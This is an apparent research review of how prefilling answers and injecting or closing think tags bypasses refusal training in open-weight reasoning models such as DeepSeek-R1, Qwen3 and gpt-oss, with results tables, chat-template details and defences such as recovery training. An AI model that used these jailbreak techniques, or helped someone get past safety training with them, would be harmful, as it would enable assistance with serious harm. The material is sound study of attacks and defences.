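# Prefilling and think-tag injection against open-weight reasoning models

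## How reasoning models produce text, and what control of decoding lets an attacker change

An open-weight model is a language model whose parameters anyone can download and run. A reasoning model is one trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 family and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight reasoning models. Their developers also train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building weapons. Prefilling is one of the simplest ways around that training. The person running the model writes the first words of its reply, and the model continues from there. With a reasoning model, that person can also write the first lines of the private reasoning, or end it before the model writes any.

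A company that serves a closed model can filter its inputs and outputs. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that anyone who runs a model locally can switch such filters off. The model's refusal training is then the main barrier left.

### One token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in. If x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply, the model M supplies

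$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where y with the subscript "<t" stands for all the reply tokens before step t. Normally the software draws even the first token from this distribution. In a prefill attack the attacker fixes the first k tokens, written ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and sampling starts only after them:

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}).$$

After an attacker forces the first k tokens of the output, token k+1 comes from the model's distribution given the request and those tokens. The probabilities are exactly the same as if the model had generated the k tokens itself. The attacker doesn't change the weights, compute gradients or run a search.

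A reasoning model has no record of whether it wrote the earlier text in its context. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, trace this to statelessness. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of these models, keeps no memory between requests, so chat software creates the impression of a conversation by resubmitting every earlier message each time. The same text arrives as the same token numbers whether the model generated it or somebody typed it into the same slot.

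A model could still detect a passage unlike its own writing, since forced tokens may be ones it would almost never have chosen. Brůna and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues that found this ability, called prefill awareness, to be inconsistent and shallow across models, though emerging in recent Claude models. Detection from style and content is uncertain, and it is presumably harder when the prefill matches the model's own style.

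### A small example with invented numbers

In this example, which uses made-up probabilities, a toy model receives a harmful request. Its first token begins a refusal with probability 0.99 and a compliant opening with probability 0.01. After a compliant opening, the model gives the harmful help with probability 0.90 and breaks off to refuse with probability 0.10. A reply that starts as a refusal never turns into help.

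Without a prefill, the toy model gives harmful help with probability 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. If an attacker forces the compliant opening, that probability rises to 0.90, and refusal falls from about 99% to 10%. The prefill removes the factor of 0.01 but doesn't change any of the model's conditional probabilities.

Suppose the developer trains the model further and lowers the chance of a compliant opening to 0.0001. The unforced risk falls a hundredfold, to 0.00009, while the forced risk stays at 0.90. Only training that changes what the model does after a compliant opening would lower the forced risk. Research from 2023 and 2024 found that refusal in real chat models, as in this toy model, depended heavily on the first few tokens.

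### From a conversation to a single text

Users see a chat as separate messages, but the model takes one continuous text as input. A chat template, a short program that developers usually ship with the weights, does the conversion. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) describes one such template. Each turn consists of a reserved token (a vocabulary entry that marks structure), the speaker's name, the message, and another reserved token that ends the turn. After the user's last message, the template opens the assistant's turn and leaves the rest for the model to generate. Prefilling adds text right after this opening, before generation starts.

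Reasoning models add a thinking block inside the assistant's turn. *ThinkBrake* (2025), a paper on shortening model reasoning, gives the full DeepSeek format: the marker for the assistant's turn, an opening think tag, the reasoning, a closing think tag, the final answer, and an end marker. Qwen3 uses the same order.

Depending on the model, the opening tag is written by the model itself or prefilled by the developer's chat template. DeepSeek observed that its R1 models sometimes skipped their reasoning by emitting an empty block, which could hurt performance, and recommended forcing replies to begin with the opening tag. According to the usage notes repeated in NVIDIA's model catalogue, the later R1-0528 no longer needs this. The template of QwQ, a reasoning model that preceded Qwen3, always writes the tag, so QwQ always reasons. By default, the original Qwen3 template lets the model choose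 whether to write it. The template for the later Qwen3-Thinking-2507, which has only a thinking mode, supplies the tag again, and Qwen's *Quickstart* warns users to expect a closing tag in the output with no opening one.

Qwen's own code in the *Quickstart* finds the end of the reasoning by searching for a single token, number 151668, so one token separates the reasoning from the answer. This contradicts a reader's comment under the Hugging Face article, which suggests that the think tags are ordinary text, probably split into several tokens.

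### Qwen3's switch for turning thinking off

The original Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning, and the official way to turn reasoning off is itself a prefill. When a developer disables thinking, the template opens the assistant's turn and inserts opening and closing think tags with only line breaks between them. The model then continues as if the reasoning were over.

This works because of how Alibaba trained the models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage called thinking mode fusion, in which the team fine-tuned a reasoning model on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The examples without reasoning kept an empty thinking block in the assistant's reply, partly so that developers could later suppress reasoning by adding such a block. The smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes by imitating the outputs of larger ones.

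*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of instruction following, compared the prompts used with thinking on and off. The user's part was identical, and the thinking-off version added only the empty block and some white space. A check over 541 test prompts found that the user's text started at the same position in both modes. Any difference in the model's behavior between the two modes, including any difference in safety, must therefore start from those few added tokens. Researchers began to measure the difference in safety in 2025.

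Qwen3 also has a thinking budget. When the reasoning reaches a set length, the software stops generation, appends a first-person sentence about having limited time, closes the thinking block, and lets the model answer. The *Quickstart* has developers build this by generating twice and inserting the text in between. The team did not train for this ability explicitly and reports that it emerged from the mixture of modes. An attacker performs the same mechanical operation by writing a line of the model's reasoning and ending the block, and the model then continues as if it had generated that text itself.

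In some newer templates, thinking mode with an empty thought produces a different prompt from switching thinking off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark of models that handle images, sound and video, cut reasoning off at various lengths, including zero. The two prompts were identical for the Qwen3.5 models. For Qwen3.8-27B, the thinking prompt had an extra line setting the reasoning effort, and for Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma it had a thinking flag. Models with these differences were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with an empty thought than with thinking switched off. An empty block can therefore create a prompt the developer never intended, in which one part calls for reasoning and another marks it as finished.

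Formats also differ between developers. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) notes that GLM-4.6V-Flash turns thinking off with a flag at the end of the user's message, and that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has no chat template, only a separate program that encodes the prompt. An attacker has to learn each format, but developers publish the formats because legitimate users need them.

### Channels in gpt-oss

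OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on a format called harmony, which uses channels instead of think tags. The assistant's turn can hold several messages, each with a header naming its channel. Reasoning goes into the analysis channel and the reply to the user into the final channel. A third channel, commentary, mostly carries calls to outside tools. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for the sum of two and two. The model writes an analysis message noting that this is simple arithmetic, ends it, and opens a final message with the answer.

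The template ends right after naming the assistant, so the model normally writes the channel name, but an attacker who controls decoding can write it instead. The attacker can insert an analysis message with no content, the counterpart of an empty thinking block, and then the header of a final message. The attacker can also skip the analysis message and start directly in the final channel.

Even in ordinary use, the developer's software can handle the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI advises developers to drop old analysis messages once the model has given a final answer. But when the model calls a tool in the middle of its reasoning, the software has to send the earlier reasoning back along with the tool's result, and the model cannot check whether that reasoning has been changed.

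### Three manipulations

An attacker who controls the assistant's turn can do three things that matter for the rest of the evidence. They differ in how much the model writes before its answer begins.

| Manipulation | What the attacker writes | What the model still writes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prefill | The first part of the thinking block | The rest of the reasoning, and the whole answer |
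| Early closing | The end of the thinking block, before any reasoning | The whole answer, without reasoning first |
| Inserted reasoning followed by an answer prefix | The reasoning, the end of the block, and the first words of the answer | Only the continuation of the answer |

After a reasoning prefill, the model can continue reasoning, recognize that the request is harmful, and refuse. Closing the reasoning early prevents further reasoning, but the model still generates the first word of the answer, so any tendency to refuse at that point can still take effect. If the attacker adds an answer prefix after the inserted reasoning, the model can refuse only by contradicting an answer that has already begun.

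Published experiments do not always separate changes to the reasoning from changes to the answer. Struppek and colleagues place their main prefills directly after the opening think tag, which makes them reasoning prefills. In a second setting, they close the think block and then prefill the answer, so the answer prefix may contribute as much to a high success rate as the missing reasoning does. Brůna and colleagues separate these effects better by crossing three kinds of answer prefix (none, a fixed phrase, or a phrase specific to the request) with the presence or absence of inserted reasoning. Comparing the six resulting conditions shows what each part adds.

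Closing the block does not always stop the reasoning, either. Struppek and colleagues found that recent models such as Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next mostly kept reasoning after the inserted closing token. The token's effect comes from training, and a likely explanation, at least for the thinking-only versions, is that Alibaba no longer trained them to answer after an empty block.

### Three attackers

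All of this assumes access to the assistant's turn. How much of that access an attacker has depends on where the model runs.

Someone who runs the weights has full control of decoding. They can write any token at any position, stop generation halfway, change a sentence and resume, or try thousands of variants without anyone watching. They can also edit the weights to remove refusal altogether, producing what hobbyists call an abliterated model. Prefilling is easier, since it needs only a few lines of code and leaves the model intact.

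Hosted services limit what users can prefill, and Brůna and colleagues found large differences among the several services they surveyed. DeepSeek's beta interface for its V4 models accepted both an answer prefix and text for the reasoning. OpenAI's interfaces ignored any user-supplied assistant text. Google's own interface for Gemini 3 refused prefills, but its OpenAI-compatible interface accepted them. Where a service offered no field for reasoning, the researchers put a fabricated thinking block in the answer field.

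An answer prefix on a hosted service can also make the model skip its reasoning as a side effect. *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a study of overthinking, used DeepSeek's prefix feature to make R1 begin its reply with a phrase introducing the answer to a maths problem. R1 skipped its reasoning and consistently gave numbers between 15 and 25, when the correct answer was 211.

Attack results from a hosted service may not show how vulnerable the weights themselves are. Brůna and colleagues attacked DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, through DeepSeek's interface, whose default safety filtering they list as undocumented. If a filter was running, the same weights could be easier to attack on a private machine than in their tests.

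Someone who can only type a user message has the least control, because the template puts their text inside the user's turn and closes that turn before opening the assistant's. They can still turn off reasoning in the original Qwen3, because the team trained it to obey a short flag in the user's message. And if the serving software converts typed copies of template markers into the real reserved tokens, text typed by the user can pass for the assistant's own.

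### What the judge sees

Experiments on refusal produce thousands of outputs, so researchers usually have another language model, the judge, label them. One common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the judge labels the output as providing the requested harmful help. Another is the safety score, the share of responses to harmful requests that the judge labels safe. The two don't necessarily add up to 100%, because a response can break a safety policy and still be useless to an attacker.

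Struppek and colleagues address that gap by grading how useful each response is. One judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, rates from 0 to 5 how much a response would help someone do harm, and the researchers count 4 or higher as a success. A second judge, Qwen3Guard 8B, gives a yes or no. The headline figures include only successes that both judges agree on, so a reply that doesn't clearly refuse but contains nothing of substance should not count.

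Both judges see only the request and what the model wrote after the prefill. Brůna and colleagues also remove the prefill before judging. Otherwise, a judge could attribute the attacker's words to the model, and some prefills would look like successful attacks before the model had produced any tokens.

Brůna and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the three models under attack, to judge responses as hits, partial hits or misses. One of the researchers re-scored 100 responses by hand and gave 92 of them the same score as the judge. That is reassuring, but the check covered only one condition on one model.

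Repeated attempts also raise the success rate, even when a prefill has no effect. Struppek and colleagues try five variants of each prefill on each request and count a success if any of the five works. The toy model above, which has a 0.9% chance of giving harmful help without a prefill, would give it at least once in 115 independent tries about 65% of the time. The researchers therefore also send every request 115 times with no prefill, to match their 23 strategies of five variants each.

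The hardest scoring decision is whether harmful content in the thinking block counts as a successful attack. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, successful attacks typically produced nearly all the harmful content in the reasoning, and the models often refused in their final answers. They count these as successes because, on inspection, the harmful text was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or working code. This seems right for an attacker who runs the weights, since that person can read every token, including the reasoning that comes before a refusal.

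If a service hides the reasoning, the user sees the same output as a refusal. OpenAI relies on this separation between reasoning and answer for gpt-oss. It did not train the analysis channel to the same safety standard as the final answer, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show the raw reasoning to end users. A study that scored only final answers would count many of the successes against R1 or Kimi as failures. The choice of what to score matters less for gpt-oss, because the most successful generic-prefill attacks on it left the analysis channel empty and produced the harmful text in the final answer.

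## 2023 to 2024: Prefilled answers and the finding that refusal depends on the first few tokens

In 2023, most published attacks on refusal worked through the user's message. The best known, GCG, appends a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request. A search guided by the model's gradients picks the tokens that make the model most likely to open its reply by agreeing. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* that such methods take one to two hours per request. They considered this unnecessary for open-weight models, because an attacker can type the agreement directly into the assistant's turn.

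### Priming attacks

Vega and colleagues compared two kinds of answer prefix. The simpler is one sentence that agrees to help and restates the request. Their own version, the priming attack, adds the first few words of the requested content and breaks off mid-sentence. They expected this to make a model less likely to switch to a refusal. A small helper model without safety training, given 15 examples, wrote each of these openings in about a second.

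The targets were chat models from the Llama-2 and Vicuna families, and the test set was 485 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. The researchers judged the responses with a classifier called Llama Guard, and one researcher also labelled the smaller Llama-2 model's responses by hand.

| Model and judge | No attack | Agreeing sentence only | Priming attack |
|---|---|---|---|
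| Llama-2 7B, Llama Guard | 0% | about 20% | 66.2% |
| Llama-2 7B, labelled by hand | 0.4% | 35.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama-2 13B, Llama Guard | 0% | 22.9% | 51.1% |
| Vicuna 7B, Llama Guard | 6.4% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Vicuna 13B, Llama Guard | 1.2% | 85.0% | 85.8% |

(The "about 20%" follows from the researchers' statement that priming was 3.3 times as successful.)

The agreeing sentence alone was enough to make Vicuna comply, and adding the start of the harmful content made almost no difference. Llama-2 often returned to refusing after the agreeing sentence, but much less often once the harmful content had begun. Even in 2023, models that refused nearly all harmful requests in normal use differed a lot in how they handled a forced opening.

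Llama Guard missed about 34% of the primed responses that the human labeller called harmful. Vega and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's reliance on apologetic phrases. The labeller counted a response as harmful even if the model backtracked after giving harmful content, and some of the successful attacks produced only very general or even incorrect information. The 91% figure therefore measures compliance, and the share of responses that would have helped an attacker was probably lower.

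Wang, Chen and colleagues found in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks* that simple, readable text was very effective when they placed it at the beginning of the output. Other researchers had been designing increasingly complex and less readable text to put in the prompt.

### Measuring how deep refusal goes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the most influential explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared each chat model with its base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no safety training. If safety training had changed the model's behavior throughout a harmful answer, the two models should differ throughout it.

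To test this, they needed harmful answers to run through both models. They took 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. For each instruction x and harmful answer y, they gave both models the first k−1 tokens of the answer and compared their predictions for token k. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

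Here π stands for a model's probabilities, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities move further apart.

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the chat model's next-token predictions differed from the base model's far more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. After those tokens, the chat model's predictions were much like the base model's. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

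A second experiment showed that changing only the opening of a response can make a model look safe. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers started the base models' responses with similar refusals, although these models had no safety training. Without a prefix, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time and the Gemma base model 85.4%. When the responses began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had already learned that ordinary text rarely fulfils a request after declining it, so safety training only has to make the first words of a refusal likely.

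### Why training stops at the opening

As in the toy model of the previous section, the probability of a whole harmful answer h is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the product down to zero through the first factor alone, which leaves a forced opening as effective as before.

According to Qi and colleagues, neither of the usual training methods does much to change the second factor. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates responses written by people, and people don't naturally write an answer that starts to give bomb-making instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model is rewarded for responses it generates itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost nothing to penalise. In the toy model with a 0.01% chance of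 a compliant opening, only about one in 10,000 sampled responses would contain one.

If this account is right, forcing a few tokens should undo most of the protection. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling Llama-2-7B-Chat with the opening tokens of the harmful answers. A GPT-4 judge scored each output from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. The success rate was near zero with no forced tokens. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, which raised it to 42.1%. It reached 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty. That last figure is not far below the 68.6% that the base model reached with no prefix. The comparison is rough, because a harmful opening would presumably have raised the base model's rate too.

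The same idea explains attacks that don't use prefilling. GCG searches for a prompt that makes an agreeing opening likely. Sampling many times with unusual settings will eventually produce an opening that isn't a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes the first few tokens most. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, six training steps on a set of 100 such examples raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%.

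The divergence measurements show only that safety training changed the first few tokens most. To test whether this shallowness causes the vulnerability, the researchers had to deepen the alignment and see whether the attacks stopped working.

### Training on harmful openings followed by refusals

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues wrote the examples that neither training method supplies, which they call safety recovery examples. Each consists of a harmful request x and the first k tokens of a harmful response h, followed directly by a refusal r.

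They started from the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained it further with this objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim D_H,\; k\sim \mathcal{P}_k}\!\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\!\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The first term rewards the model for assigning high probability to the refusal, given the request and the first k harmful tokens. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model is not trained to produce them. In half the cases k is zero, which makes the example an ordinary refusal, and in the other half k is a random whole number from 1 to 100.

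The second term protects the model's usefulness by teaching it to keep answering harmless instructions as before. The set D_B pairs harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset with the original model's own responses. The researchers set α to 0.2, and each batch had 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones.

The safety set D_H had only 256 requests, none of them in the test sets. The original chat model generated the refusals, and a copy that the researchers had jailbroken by fine-tuning generated the harmful responses. Ten passes through the set at 16 examples per batch take only 160 updates.

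| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 forced tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 forced tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 forced tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 forced tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in the harmful answers, as the theory predicts. The model became slightly less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

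I find this much stronger evidence than the divergence measurements, because the researchers changed the depth and the attacks weakened.

 The test openings also came from a different model than the training ones, so Llama-2 had not simply memorised one style of harmful text.

### Where recovery examples fall short

Qi and colleagues tested the remedy on one 7B model. They applied it after the model's safety training was finished, because Meta had not released the data or methods behind the original alignment. They describe the remedy as an initial step that adaptive attacks may defeat.

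Recovery training offers only partial protection against an attacker who has the weights and a little computing power to retrain them. After full fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the model with recovery training gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original.

An attacker who controls decoding can also get around recovery training. The training makes a harmful next token improbable, but the token can still rank second or third behind the refusal, and the attacker can select it anyway. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* describes an attack that, at every step, picks a harmful token from the 20 most likely and ignores any refusals ranked above it. The proposed fix, PRESTO, trains the model to attend less to the harmful prefill. It improved the average score on StrongREJECT, a measure of harmful compliance, by up to 4.7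 times across three open models. This attack takes more work than writing an opening and letting the model continue, and the low success rates in the table apply only to the simpler attack.

Later training methods can also affect tokens further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe response. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with a standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and 9.0 with a staged version of that method. The staged version also defended better against prefilling.

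*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal states partway through harmful responses and found only a weak signal of harm at ordinary generated tokens. When the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn, the states at those tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless responses, and the separation was clearer in longer responses. This suggests that models may already have much of the information they need to recover, and that shallow alignment is at least partly a failure to act on it.

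Some defences don't change the model's weights. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) added example responses to the prompt that start to comply, then say "however" and refuse. This helped against prefilling, but defences of this type often make models too cautious with harmless requests. *J-Anchor* (2026) reads the model's harm and refusal signals before the prefill and uses them to restore refusal during generation. A company hosting a model could use either method, but someone running the weights at home would omit both.

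### Better answer prefixes

Attackers could improve on the standard agreeing sentence. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tested how much its wording matters on Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using 100 AdvBench requests. They compared the standard sentence with two variants, one that changed only the punctuation and spacing at the end and one that turned the sentence into a title. They also counted how often at least one of the three versions worked.

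| Model | Best single prefix | Any of three prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 21% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 99% |

On Qwen3-8B, the standard sentence worked 61% of the time, and the version with different punctuation worked 98% of the time. A developer who tested only the standard sentence would have underestimated the risk. None of the three models naturally opens a response with the standard sentence, even for harmless requests, and Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggest that this limits its effect. They advise researchers to test defences against a range of prefixes.

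Qwen3-8B was also the model least likely to comply when there was no attack. Gemma-7B resisted best, apparently because it often began as the prefix directed and then broke off to refuse, sometimes in the middle of an incoherent passage. Training on recovery examples produces this same behavior, but it is unclear why Gemma shows it more than the other models.

The two researchers also combined prefilling with GCG by optimising a string of tokens inside the assistant's turn. This raised the success rate on Gemma to 31%, but on Llama and Qwen it did worse than the prefixes that took little compute. All the prefix experiments together took about 7 hours on an A100 GPU, while running ordinary GCG on the 100 requests took about 64. Their version of GCG performed poorly by the standards of earlier papers, so its low success rates are weak evidence of how well GCG can do, but the difference in running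 time is harder to dismiss.

Automatically rewriting the prefix is even more effective. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis cite 2025 work by Li and colleagues in which adaptive prefills succeeded more than 99% of the time on several leading models, including closed models whose interfaces accept prefills.

### Would reasoning help?

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that answer without reasoning first. Qwen3-8B can reason first, but prefilling an answer at the start of its turn probably prevents this. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it was unclear whether a model that reasons before answering would recover by itself.

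Reasoning models seemed more likely to recover from a harmful prefill because they often notice mistakes in their own work and change course, which is close to what recovery examples teach. A thinking block also gives them room to do this before the answer starts. But Qi and colleagues' argument about training also applies to reasoning. If a model's reasoning about harmful requests nearly always starts safely during training, the model gets little practice at recovering from a harmful start. An attacker can write that start, or close the block before the model has reasoned at all.

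## 2025: What happens when the thinking block is closed before it starts

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFECHAIN* that models from the DeepSeek-R1 family became safer when the thinking block was closed early, even though this took away their chance to notice while reasoning that a request was harmful. With normal reasoning, six of these models responded unsafely to between 45% and 81% of a set of plainly harmful requests. With an empty thinking block, none responded unsafely to more than 5%.

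### Three ways to change how much a model reasons

The six models are distilled versions of R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. Jiang and colleagues also tested the full R1 with normal reasoning, but left it out of the experiments that changed the reasoning.

ZeroThink closes the thinking block early by forcing the response to begin with an empty one. LessThink fills the block with one ready-made sentence, written as if the model had decided it could answer without much thought. MoreThink makes the reasoning longer. Whenever the model generates the closing tag, the software removes it, sometimes adds a word such as "Wait", and lets the model continue. The software stops doing this after ten removals or 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

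The researchers used StrongReject, a set of 310 requests that openly violate safety policies, and 250 prompts from WildJailbreak in which a language model had disguised harmful requests with tactics that real users try. They chose Llama Guard to judge the reasoning and the answer together because its verdicts matched human labels on 88.2% of 272 responses, more than any of the three alternatives. That figure is probably inflated, because they had left out another 88 responses that the human labellers found too ambiguous.

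The table gives the safety score when the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Model | Requests | Normal reasoning | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | StrongReject | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| | WildJailbreak | 48.8% | 92.8% | 68.4% | 61.2% |
| R1 distilled, 7B | StrongReject | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| | WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
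| R1 distilled, 8B | StrongReject | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| | WildJailbreak | 48.8% | 96.8% | 70.8% | 52.0% |
| R1 distilled, 14B | StrongReject | 42.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 73.2% |
| | WildJailbreak | 54.8% | 97.6% | 81.2% | 57.6% |
| R1 distilled, 32B | StrongReject | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
| | WildJailbreak | 57.2% | 98.8% | 92.4% | 58.8% |
| R1 distilled, 70B | StrongReject | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
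| | WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

A score of 99.7% on StrongReject means one unsafe response in 310. The same researchers also retrained the 7B model on about 40,000 examples of safe reasoning, which raised its StrongReject score only from 36.4% to 53.4%.

The protection is weaker against someone who tries repeatedly. The researchers also sampled five responses to each of 50 WildJailbreak prompts. With ZeroThink, at least one of the five was unsafe for 16% of the prompts on the 7B model and 18% on the 8B model.

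### Did the answers become safer, or only the scores?

Jiang and colleagues suggest that these models have a strong "instinct" for safety. In their view, unsafe reasoning leads a model to give unsafe answers, and a model with an empty thinking block relies on its instinct instead.

Part of the improvement, though, comes from the scoring. Llama Guard evaluated the reasoning as well as the answer, so a response with harmful reasoning and a polite refusal could count as unsafe. When the thinking block is empty, only the answer is evaluated.

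Another experiment in the same paper helps estimate how much this matters. The researchers split normal responses from the six models and the full R1 into reasoning and answer, and used Llama Guard to judge each separately.

| | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer both safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Only the reasoning unsafe | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the answer unsafe | 1.7% | 6.5% |
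| Reasoning and answer both unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

Deleting the reasoning from these responses and leaving the answers unchanged would raise the share of safe responses from 41.1% to 63.5% on StrongReject and from 49.0% to 57.1% on WildJailbreak. ZeroThink reached at least 95% and 89%, respectively. The absence of reasoning to score can therefore explain a good part of the gain on StrongReject but little of it on WildJailbreak, and the rest must come from different answers.

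The same figures fit the idea that unsafe reasoning leads to unsafe answers. On StrongReject, the answer was unsafe in about 61% of cases with unsafe reasoning and 4% of cases with safe reasoning. This correlation alone wouldn't prove much, because a request that is hard to recognize as harmful could produce both unsafe reasoning and an unsafe answer. But ZeroThink removes the reasoning while leaving the request unchanged, and the answers become safer.

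MoreThink, which lengthens the reasoning, made all six models somewhat safer. If reasoning were only a source of harm, it should have made them less safe. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a longer trace gives the model more opportunity to reflect on where its reasoning is going. Another explanation may be that Llama Guard misses more harm in very long texts, since the researchers checked it against human labels only on responses of normal length. On WildJailbreak, MoreThink added less than 7 points for every model except the smallest.

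The origin of the "instinct" is also unclear. Only the 70B model started from a version that its developer had already trained as an assistant. The other five started from base models, so their tendency to refuse after an empty block probably came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning or from refusals in the base models' training text.

### Why another model could behave in the opposite way

The distilled R1 models often produced harmful text while reasoning, so skipping the reasoning removed a source of harm. But other models rely on their reasoning to recognize harmful requests. Deliberative alignment, for example, trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. An empty thinking block would remove that safeguard, and could make the model much less safe if it had little other refusal training.

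The R1 results therefore can't show how early closing affects reasoning models in general. In the empty-channel attacks on gpt-oss, early closing may have the opposite effect.

### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

The original Qwen3 turns thinking off by inserting an empty thinking block, which allows a cleaner comparison because both modes use the same weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four sizes of the model on 1,636 harmful prompts from two public benchmarks, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench. Each model gave one response per prompt in each mode. A Claude model judged the final answers separately from the reasoning, which avoids the scoring problem in the R1 experiment.

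| Model | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Paired difference in points (95% interval) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 (3.9 to 8.4) | below 0.001 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 (7.1 to 11.4) | below 0.001 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 (1.5 to 4.9) | below 0.001 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 (0.1 to 3.4) | 0.0535 |

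The paired differences include only prompts that the model answered in both modes, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the percentages.

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where the verdict changed between modes. If thinking made no difference, about as many answers should change from safe to unsafe as the other way. The test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Chance is a very poor explanation for the results of the three smaller models. For the 8B model, a split this uneven would happen by chance about 5% of the time, just over the usual threshold, although the interval calculated by another method lies just above zero. The 8B result clearly misses the stricter threshold of 0.0083, which Latif and colleagues also give to allow for six comparisons.

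The experiment can't establish that the effect shrinks as models grow, because the larger models also ran at lower numerical precision. Latif and colleagues ran the 0.6B and 1.7B models in 16-bit precision and the 4B and 8B models with weights compressed to 4 bits. Each model used the same precision in both modes, so compression can't by itself create the difference between modes, but it could change the size of that difference.

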